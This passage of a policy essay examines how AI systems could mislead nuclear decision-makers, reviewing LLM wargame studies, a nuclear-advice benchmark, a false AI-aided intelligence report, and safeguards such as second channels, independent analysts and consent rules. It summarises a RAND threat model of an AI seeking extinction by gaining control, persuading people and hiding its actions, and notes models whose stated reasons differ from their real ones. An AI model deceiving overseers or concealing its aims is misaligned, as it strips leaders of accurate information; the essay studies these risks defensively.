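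Whether an order passes these legal tests depends on the facts. A senior officer would probably object to a sudden order to destroy the missile bases of a country at peace, but the same order could look lawful if the officer had read convincing reports that those missiles were about to launch. A deception that reached both the president and Strategic Command would therefore weaken the legal check as well as the president's own doubts.

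In China, too, only one person can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers. That person is the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. On paper, Pakistan leaves decisions on nuclear use to a committee of ministers and senior officers chaired by the prime minister, though outside analysts generally think the army has the most influence. A deceiver would have to convince more people to sway a committee, but its members might all have read the same intelligence.

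### What officials want AI to do

*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) describes a March 2025 panel at which American officers discussed their plans for AI. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cybersecurity. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human, the president, would always make the decision to use a weapon.

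In late 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command was developing decision support tools that would use AI. He wanted AI to help sort intelligence and track the state of his forces. If a president asked how to carry out a plan, Cotton hoped to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also said that AI must never make the decisions.

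A mistake would have very different effects in each of these jobs.

| Task for AI | What a mistake could change |
|---|---|
| Choosing a route for a message | Whether an order arrives in time |
| Predicting equipment failures | Which equipment is ready |
| Watching networks for intruders | Whether staff notice an attack on their systems |
| Sorting intelligence | What leaders believe about an enemy |
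| Preparing options | What leaders choose between |

Only the last two tasks give AI much chance to influence a decision, and Gebara's promise covers neither. Neuman saw part of the problem and wanted a human in the loop because otherwise nobody could tell whether corrupted data had spoiled the output. But a person can catch bad data only by comparing it with something else, as officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

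Scharre and Depp report that, as of June 2026, the Pentagon was still working on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. It had also used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

During that war, in the spring of 2026, the US military circulated an intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was entirely false, but the military began to act on it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that the military planned to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source thought the incident had "almost started a war".

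The account relies on unnamed sources, and it is not publicly known how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Boarding a ship is also much less serious than a nuclear strike. But the commanders acted on what looked like ordinary intelligence, without handing any decision to a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

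### The study behind the 95% figure

Much of the public worry about AI and nuclear war comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study that headlines summarized as nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. In the study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

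The fighting escalated to tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Only three games reached all-out nuclear war, and a model deliberately chose it in one of them. The other two resulted from a rule Payne added to imitate accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, including a threat, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something up to three steps more violent. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

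Critics object that these accidents always made things worse. Real confusion can also delay an attack or cause an order to go astray. Repeated risk also makes an accident likely. If each nuclear-level action carries a 10% risk, ten of them would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time, and 86% of Payne's games had one. This is a strong objection to the count of all-out wars, but it probably matters less for the 95% figure, because the models often chose tactical strikes and gave reasons for them.

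The scoring may have influenced the results more than the accidents did. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding meant losing territory, and no model conceded in any game. The scoring left out the dead, the survivors and the rest of the world, all of which a real leader would also have to consider.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used the weapons every time and won 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Still, someone choosing an AI adviser who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have judged it cautious.

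### Asking models for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested models in a way closer to how a government might use them. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models what a particular country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order.

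Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These results seem to conflict with Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the explanation is that Payne's headline figure counts games, while the benchmark counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games would contain at least one. The scoring, accidents, deadlines and a rival that retaliated could explain the rest of the difference.

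The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one, then show the president only that answer. If a model recommends a threat one time in five, five attempts will produce at least one such recommendation about 67% of the time.

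Wording affected the advice of some models. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some questions saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. A frightened official might therefore describe the situation in alarming terms and receive advice that seems to confirm the fear. The country being advised had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

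### What these games can show about real leaders

Because no human leaders took part in either study, the results show what models choose but not what a leader would do with their advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers, so the benchmark can't show whether 8% or 22% is unusually high. The small experiment with fictional North Korean crises comes closer to testing how leaders respond to advice, and most of its participants rejected the recommendation to strike.

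Leo Keay, a researcher who runs similar simulations, argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defense institute RUSI, that Payne's results offer only limited insight into how a real crisis would escalate. He considers the games useful for exploring how a war might develop, but not for predicting it. In his own simulations of a war over Taiwan and a wider war, nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional fighting, well before its survival as a country was at stake. Exercises with human players gave similar results, but Keay had supplied his models with lessons from wargames, as well as military doctrine and historical cases, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

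Keay's use for these models is sensible, but its value depends on how staff present the results. An analyst who ran hundreds of simulations could not show them all to a president in a crisis. The analyst, or another AI system, would have to pick a few, and the president might assume they were a fair sample.

### Whether a leader would defer to AI

P. W. Singer, the military technology specialist who wrote the AI Frontiers article, makes the best case that these simulations test something that will not happen. Top politicians have great confidence in their own judgment, and Singer doubts that they would let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide whether to start a nuclear war. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

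Singer also argues that armed forces have little practical need for AI to choose nuclear targets. In the war with Iran, AI helped American forces find and strike thousands of targets, many of which moved. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners have usually selected them long before a war. An enemy could also try to corrupt the information an AI system receives.

Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* reports a fear among specialists that people with the power to launch nuclear weapons could come to rely on AI so heavily that they would launch on its advice. Singer's argument that leaders will keep their distance from AI seems stronger, at least for a single dramatic recommendation. A president who had used an AI system every day for years might behave differently, but there is no public evidence of a leader giving up a decision of this kind.

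The self-confidence that Singer relies on can also cause problems. McDermott (2026) argues that leaders who centralize power are prone to psychological biases that lead to bad decisions, and that AI adds to the risk of misperception. Such a leader might refuse orders from a machine but still welcome a briefing that supported what they already wanted to do.

Singer believes AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. He points out that deepfakes and other online fakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. He also warns that people under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and later dropped them. If Singer is right about this, whoever or whatever supplies the first assessment in a short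 crisis could greatly influence even a leader who trusts nobody.

### Overconfidence in a better adviser

Better AI might prevent mistakes like the false report about the Chinese ship, but *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that it could also create a new danger. The same abilities that reduced a system's routine errors would let it mislead people more convincingly. Leaders who had seen it succeed many times might become too confident in a crisis.

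A more accurate AI adviser could let more bad recommendations through if its users stop checking its work. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its users, who know this, check its work and catch 95% of the errors. About one bad recommendation gets through in every 200 cases. If a better adviser is wrong in only 1 case out of 100 but its users have stopped checking, about two get through in every 200 cases. Its users would have to catch half of its errors to bring that number back down to one.

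Calabria worries most about a leader who overestimates what a first strike could achieve. If a rival had 300 missiles and an AI system reported that an attack would destroy 99% of them, when it would really destroy 90%, the president would expect three missiles to survive, but 30 would. Both percentages sound impressive in a briefing, but at 90% the rival could destroy many more cities.

This argument is weakest in assuming that better AI would lead to too much confidence. An accurate system might just as well show that some missiles would certainly survive, which would give a president good reason not to attack. Calabria's fear applies mainly to claims that nobody can test beforehand. A president can check whether a system was right about yesterday's troop movements, but no country has ever tried to disarm a nuclear power by surprise. A good record on ordinary questions could therefore lead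 a president to trust the system too much on whether such an attack would work.

### Bad decisions from accurate facts

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology, wrote *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They think ordinary human weaknesses could be enough to cause disaster once AI delivers information faster than people can take it in, even if the system isn't powerful and makes no false statements.

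One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win by continuing to fight, or it could end the war sooner, without losing more troops, by launching a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

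The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so the comparison helped them see the difference. But support for using one nuclear strike or the other rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people looked moderate next to the larger attack.

The participants read clear casualty figures, and nobody lied to them or told them what to choose, but the list of options still changed what many of them wanted. Slovic and Lin connect this to a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis. Cotton's hope of producing options within minutes raises the same concern. A person or program has to decide which options go on the list, and adding a terrible one could make a slightly less terrible one more attractive.

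The survey is limited as evidence about presidents because its participants were ordinary adults who knew that no one would die and had no advisers or lawyers to argue with. The rise to 40% may also be partly due to people answering for a second time. Any human planner could write the same list, so the survey does not show that AI would make matters worse. AI would add speed and volume, but Slovic and Lin offer no experiment to support their argument about these.

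The argument fits the history of false alarms. In one example, an AI system correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation for an attack. American intelligence faced the same problem during the Able Archer exercise of 1983.

### Persuasion as part of a deliberate plan

Slovic and Lin's account does not depend on a hostile AI system. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, led a team that studied the opposite case, an AI system that sets out to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that such a system would have to meet four requirements. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical means, such as launch systems or chemical plants, and be able to keep going after human society had collapsed. It would also have to persuade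 people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.

Vermeer's team concluded that a system lacking any of the four would fail. They also thought that nuclear war alone would probably not cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. The team considered engineered diseases and powerful greenhouse gases more plausible ways to cause extinction, though very hard to carry out.

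Vermeer's conclusion is reassuring, but it covers only extinction. He agrees that a nuclear war would be a cataclysm, and an AI system could help cause one while lacking most of what he lists as necessary for extinction. It would not need a goal or the ability to survive without humans, and it would not need to control any missiles if it had persuaded the people who do. Vermeer thinks none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but the analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship apparently did so by mistake. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are therefore a poor guide to the risk that AI advice will contribute to a nuclear war.

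### How a leader can be misled without deferring

The disagreement is about whether an AI system can influence leaders through its choice and presentation of facts, even if they would never knowingly take instructions from a machine. Singer's argument about self-confidence explains why a president would reject an order from an AI system, but not how the president would notice that a summary had left something out.

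Suppose a rival's forces are on the move, and the president thinks there is a 10% chance that they are preparing an attack and a 90% chance that they are holding an exercise. Ten accurate, independent reports come in. Four describe activity that is twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and six describe activity that is twice as likely during an exercise as before an attack. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an attack is about 3% given all ten reports, but the president would calculate 64% if only the first four arrived and nothing suggested that others were missing.

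| Reports in the briefing | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| All ten | about 3% |
| Only the four that suggest an attack | 64% |
| Only the six that suggest an exercise | about 0.2% |

In every row, the president reasons perfectly, reads only true information and defers to nobody. A president who knew that six reports were missing would be more careful, but summaries rarely list what they omit. As the last row shows, a one-sided selection could just as easily hide a real attack.

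Human aides also choose what a president sees, and General Butler complained that human planners in the Cold War pushed presidents toward a launch. Presidents have some protection against this, since an aide from another agency may have read the missing reports and may point them out. That protection shrinks if the agencies all use the same AI system to sort their intelligence. An aide can also explain under questioning why a report did not seem important, but a language model's explanation may not be the real reason. In the North Korean experiment, GPT-3.5 followed advice that its explanations did not mention.

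The evidence supports Singer on open deference to AI and his critics on the selection of information. The false report about the Chinese ship set forces in motion without anyone asking a machine for a decision, and accurate numbers changed people's choices in the nuclear survey. It is unknown how large the effect would be on a real president with experienced advisers and strong views. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people work with these models. A useful experiment would test whether officials reach different decisions when given different AI summaries of the same reports, but no government is known to have published such an experiment.

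## Changes that would make the checks harder to deceive

A president who reads a one-sided summary can't correct it by thinking harder, so useful reforms change what information reaches the president or who else has to agree before the forces act. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three types. Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits the damage one compromised person or machine can do, by restricting how much of the force it can reach and avoiding weaknesses that many parts share. Soundness of command tests the order itself, by requiring a second party's agreement or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

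Torges mainly considers future forces of autonomous weapons, which a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system might take over from a single point at the top. He argues that leaders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, because both protect their own control. They often resist soundness, because it binds them and usually requires their agreement. The history of coded locks fits this argument, since President Kennedy ordered locks that would bind officers and allies, and it was officers who resisted.

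This makes deception harder to guard against. A misled president gives a genuine order, so integrity of command does not stop it, and only a check on soundness tests the order directly. But the ideas behind integrity and containment can also protect the information that reaches the president, and leaders have less reason to object to that.

### Training people to spot deception

Another remedy is to teach people to recognize lies without changing the system. Companies have tried this for years against phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick staff into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

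The best test of this method is a trial at a large California hospital system, reported by Ho, Mirian and colleagues in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, the researchers sent more than 19,500 employees simulated phishing emails, drawn from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

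On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of the control group clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and the trained groups clicked on that one about as often. More than half of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

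One explanation is that few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

Such a small improvement hardly matters if an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose 100 people receive a message and each independently has a 10% chance of falling for it. The chance that all 100 resist is about 1 in 38,000. If training cuts each person's chance of falling for it to 8.3%, that rises to about 1 in 6,000.

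Training of this kind can even make people more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found this in *Phishing in Organizations*, which followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) suggests this may happen because the training can leave employees overconfident.

Lain and colleagues had more success when they pooled employees' reports of suspicious emails, which quickly exposed new attacks. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 5% chance of reporting a message, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. A military staff could do the same by giving junior analysts an easy way to flag a doubtful report to everyone who has received it. This approach would help much less with a briefing that only the president and a few advisers see.

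Missile crews and intelligence analysts train much harder than hospital staff, so the 1.7-point figure does not measure what military training could achieve. Training people to recognize a particular system's faults may also work better than a general warning about lies. In the small experiment with fictional North Korean crises, people who had seen the AI adviser fail once were much less likely to follow its bad advice. Still, the persuasion experiments suggest that few people, if any, can tell true claims from false ones, since participants felt no more deceived by partners who made more false claims.

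### Why security engineers avoid relying on suspicion

Security engineers prefer checks that still work after an attacker has fooled someone. One example is a physical security key, a small device that an employee plugs into a computer to log in. The key responds only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake page still can't give the attacker access.

In the summer of 2022, similar fake text messages tricked employees at two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, into entering their passwords on a fake page. The attackers got into Twilio's systems. Cloudflare says three of its employees gave away their passwords, but the attackers still could not log in because that also required a physical key.

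Authentication codes already give nuclear crews a check of this kind, but no such check can show a president whether a rival is preparing to attack. The nearest equivalent is for staff to compare every report with other evidence, whether or not anything seems wrong. If they check only suspicious reports, they will miss forgeries that seem genuine.

### Integrity of command and the second channel

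The simplest such comparison is to confirm a message over a second channel agreed in advance. For example, an official who receives an important call from a foreign minister hangs up and calls the ministry on a line the two governments have already set up. This stops impersonation however good the imitation is, because the forger does not control the second line. It doesn't protect against a real minister who lies or sincerely repeats a false report.

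The hoaxes of the past two decades support this measure. A call to the real minister exposed the false Indian threat of 2008, and a call to head office exposed the Arup fraud, but both calls came late because nobody had made them a routine first step. Dawn reported that Pakistani staff skipped their usual verification because of the tension. If that is right, a rule that allows exceptions in an emergency would be weakest when officials most needed it.

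Confirming calls between leaders on a second line would barely reduce readiness. The weapons stay as they are, and the leader loses a few minutes and might seem impolite. Readiness would suffer much more if missile crews had to confirm every launch order in the same way, since an enemy could then block retaliation by cutting the second line. This always/never tradeoff is a reason to start with conversations and leave launch orders alone.

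A dedicated line makes this kind of confirmation easier. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used written messages instead of speech so each side had time to translate and think. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a wider version called CATALINK, which would connect the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Each leader would have a simple device for sending short encrypted messages over a network designed to keep working during a war. The designs would be open so every government could inspect the equipment before trusting it. No government is publicly known to use CATALINK.

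CATALINK would block forged messages from foreign leaders. It would also let a leader ask about things sensors cannot determine, such as whether a rocket is carrying scientific instruments. But equipment alone is not enough. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2008, and the alert still happened. The Pentagon said China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Norway told Russia about its research rocket before launching it in 1995, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews.

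### Containment and separate analysts

Separate sources protect against a deception that enters through one report, one person or one piece of software. The 1979 and 1980 false alarms are good evidence that separate sources help, because officers could compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors. Keeping those direct feeds would cost money but would not reduce readiness, and the comparison takes minutes at most.

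In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 test as a real attack, because realistic test data imitate everything the sensors would report in one. Whether it would have done so depends on where it got its data. The real radars and satellites showed no attack, so a system with its own connection to them could have detected that the test data conflicted with their readings, while a system that received only the simulated data could not have.

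The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence, according to Agahi. The technology could show analysts connections they would otherwise miss. But if the combined picture replaces the original feeds, one corrupted program can mislead everyone who looks at it.

Independent analysts are harder to arrange than independent sensors. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. The Americans had very little access to him. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. Several agencies had repeated his claims, so their agreement looked like confirmation even though it rested largely on the same source.

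The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept the official view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and its objection appeared in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002. Few members of Congress are thought to have read the whole document before voting to authorize the war. An independent view is therefore of little use if it appears only in a document that decision-makers do not read.

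People who rely on the same AI model could reach the same false agreement even without a shared informant. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thinking that helps people notice what the model has missed. Their argument is theoretical, but it agrees with the correlation formula, under which a second person adds little if both tend to make the same mistakes.

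Two teams would need different software and, where possible, different sources to avoid making the same errors. Neither could see the other's conclusions until both had written their own. The main drawback is the extra time and staff required. A few extra hours would probably do no harm in a crisis lasting days, but a ten-minute decision would leave no time for a second team, so the protection would have to come from sensors. Another drawback is that a president who hears two opposite assessments may hesitate when an attack is real.

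Leaders might resist using separate analysts more than Torges's argument implies. These analysts protect a leader's control from a deceiver, but they also contradict the leader in front of others. The president could stop asking for their opinion.

### Keeping AI out of named tasks

Governments could also contain the problem by keeping AI out of certain jobs. Lin offers a test for deciding which. A use of AI is less risky if little depends on it, businesses already use it, people have time to review the output, there is a clear way to tell whether the output is right, and staff can isolate and repair a failure. By this test, predicting when a missile part will wear out is much less risky than judging whether a rival's leaders intend to attack, where the stakes are enormous and nobody can check the answer until it is too late.

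A ban on AI in that second job would block both accidental errors by the AI and deliberate manipulation through it. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 is evidence that the danger is real. Agahi also cites the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026, as a warning against acting on inadequately verified intelligence. However, a ban would slow analysis and remove any help that AI might give in recognizing a false alarm.

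IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* is more permissive. It accepts that commanders will use AI advice and recommends clear human accountability, research on reliability and security, purchasing standards that make the systems easier to monitor, and better training. This approach would keep more of the benefits but require much more of the people who use the systems.

Briefings could easily carry labels stating which parts came from AI and which reports the system had used. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a warning alone would do little, since participants changed their minds even when they knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. A list of the original reports would help more, because an aide could read them and see what the summary had left out. Anyone who rewrote the briefing on its way to the president would also have to keep the label, or the president would read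 an AI system's conclusion under an analyst's name.

An international ban would be difficult to enforce. Satellites can count missile silos, but Lin explains that even inspectors inside a building could not tell what a computer was doing without examining the code running on it. A country can still restrict its own use of AI without checking on its rivals, and doing so would provide most of the protection against AI misleading its leaders.

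### What promises of human control leave open

Most official promises are about who makes the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain has promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". These promises would rule out letting a machine launch missiles by itself, but hardly anyone has proposed that.

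The American and French commitments go further. The United States has promised that people will stay involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. France has endorsed a statement with similar wording about its own sovereign decisions. The word "informing" seems to cover warning and intelligence as well as the launch. However, neither text specifies what the human has to do, so an officer who forwards an AI summary without reading the original reports arguably counts as involved.

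In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act, the U.S. Congress set a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. All three concern what happens after an order is given. The section also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms that it allows this use.

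In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act with stronger language. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons and military AI, a phrase that Pentagon policy already contained without a clear definition. The draft adds some detail, for example by requiring that operators get adequate monitoring data and be able to intervene.

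Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the committee, voted against the whole bill but praised its AI rules. Her office described them in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) as ensuring that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". That describes the nuclear provision accurately, but a president misled by an AI system would still satisfy the provision.

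Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closer to the problem. It would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets and from carrying out a launch. For other high-risk military uses, it would require that the people responsible have access to the information needed to understand the basis of important AI outputs, and a procedure for sending doubtful outputs to other people for review. AI companies under contract would have to tell the Pentagon about deceptive behavior by their models, generally within seven days. The bill's weak point is the access requirement, which applies only "to the extent technically feasible". A language model's explanation may not give the real reason for its answer, so providing that access might often be infeasible.

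| Commitment | What it promises | Whether it covers how the leader is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Britain | Human political control of the weapons | No |
| United States and France | Human involvement in informing and executing the decision | Yes, but not what the human must check |
| Section 1638 | AI does not compromise the weapons, the messages or the human steps after an order | No |
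| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | No AI in the decision to launch | No |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | No AI in nuclear targeting or launch, and access to the basis of other high-risk outputs | Partly |

Neither 2026 text had become law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defense bill that the full House had passed with a Senate bill that had passed only in committee. The Arms Control Association described the AI rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

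A human can make the final decision with very different amounts of information. Three presidents might face the same movement of enemy forces. One reads all ten intelligence reports, another reads the four that an AI system selected, and the third sees only the words "attack likely" on a screen. If all three order a strike, a human has decided in each case. NTI (2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report based on interviews with 32 experts, raises the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can make the human's information unreliable. To address this, a promise to keep a human in the loop would have to specify what that person must be able to see, such as the original reports and at least one assessment made without AI.

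### Soundness of command and more time to decide

A country can give its leader more time by relying less on launch on warning, which means firing before incoming warheads land. If the president planned to wait until a warhead had landed, the absence of explosions would expose a false warning. Waiting would therefore defeat every deception that depends on an imaginary missile attack, including ones that fooled the radar, the satellites and all the president's advisers.

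The evidence from false alarms supports the measure. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was finally reassured when no missiles hit. Britain already has a force that does not depend on quick launches, because it keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no silos to lose. In 2013, President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, but he kept the ability to do it.

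Waiting does harm only if the attack is real, but then the harm could be severe. The United States might lose most of its silo missiles and have to rely on submarines and any bombers that had escaped. Lin notes that getting rid of the silo missiles would remove the pressure to launch them, though he doesn't take a position on doing so. He also warns that AI combined with better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find, which would make waiting much more dangerous.

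More time would not help leaders correct a false belief that they can't test by waiting to see whether an explosion occurs. A president who wrongly thinks a rival will attack next week could still believe it three days later, especially if the same misleading reports keep arriving.

### A second official's consent

The most direct way to check that an order is sound is to require someone else to agree to it. Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, both at Columbia University, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the secretary of defense should have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. The requirement would apply only to first use, so it would not slow retaliation for a nuclear attack.

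Bills in Congress would go further. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly introduced a bill, first in 2016, that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized one. A bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith would make it American policy never to use nuclear weapons first. Neither bill has become law.

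A second official would stop some deceptions that had worked on the president alone. Someone might have flattered the president for months, or exploited a personal grudge, without influencing the attorney general. Milgram's experiments also suggest that one open refusal makes it easier for others to refuse. But two officials who have read the same false intelligence will probably agree, as several hundred legislators did in the Iraq vote. Betts and Waxman's certifications would test whether the order was valid and legal, but an attack's legality depends partly on facts that a deceiver may have supplied.

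The exception for retaliation leaves another gap. If a false warning convinced the president that enemy missiles were in flight, everyone involved would think they were retaliating, so the rule for first use would not apply. The 2017 version of Lieu and Markey's bill let the president determine whether an enemy had launched a nuclear strike. A consent rule therefore helps mainly against slow deceptions about a rival's plans. Relying less on launch on warning would help with quick deceptions about incoming missiles.

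Opponents argue that a consent rule would weaken American promises to defend allies, some of which rely on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. An enemy might also doubt that the president could get the signatures in time. Some lawyers think Congress cannot limit the president's powers as commander in chief this way. A president could also weaken the check by replacing a defense secretary who refuses, though the dismissal would take time and attract attention.

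Torges's point about incentives is strongest here, because no president since 1945 has volunteered to share sole authority. Officials have sometimes improvised checks instead. In August 1974, during President Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on an unusual order from the White House. He had no clear authority to add this step, and nobody knows whether the commanders would have followed it. A published rule would be more reliable than a private instruction like his.

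### The review of nuclear fail-safes

In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to carry it out. Supporters wanted the reviewers to consider cyberattacks and false warnings as well as theft and accidents. No detailed findings are publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered the risk that an AI system might mislead a president.

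An earlier review, which Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired from 1990 to 1992, also remained mostly secret. It reportedly led the Navy to add coded controls to its submarine missiles later in the 1990s. If so, its best-known result was another check against unauthorized use, which protected the president's control without restricting it.

Reviews do not reduce readiness, and a public summary need not reveal any weakness. The Senate committee's 2026 draft includes a related idea, a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. If the Pentagon kept such a record honestly, it would help show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which the famous false alarms cannot show. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure that new systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration had proposed cutting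 that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Two measures compared

The choice between these measures depends on what kind of deception is most likely. For example, a country with 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea might be considering both giving up launch on warning and adding a second team of analysts, who would read the original reports and write their own assessment for the president.

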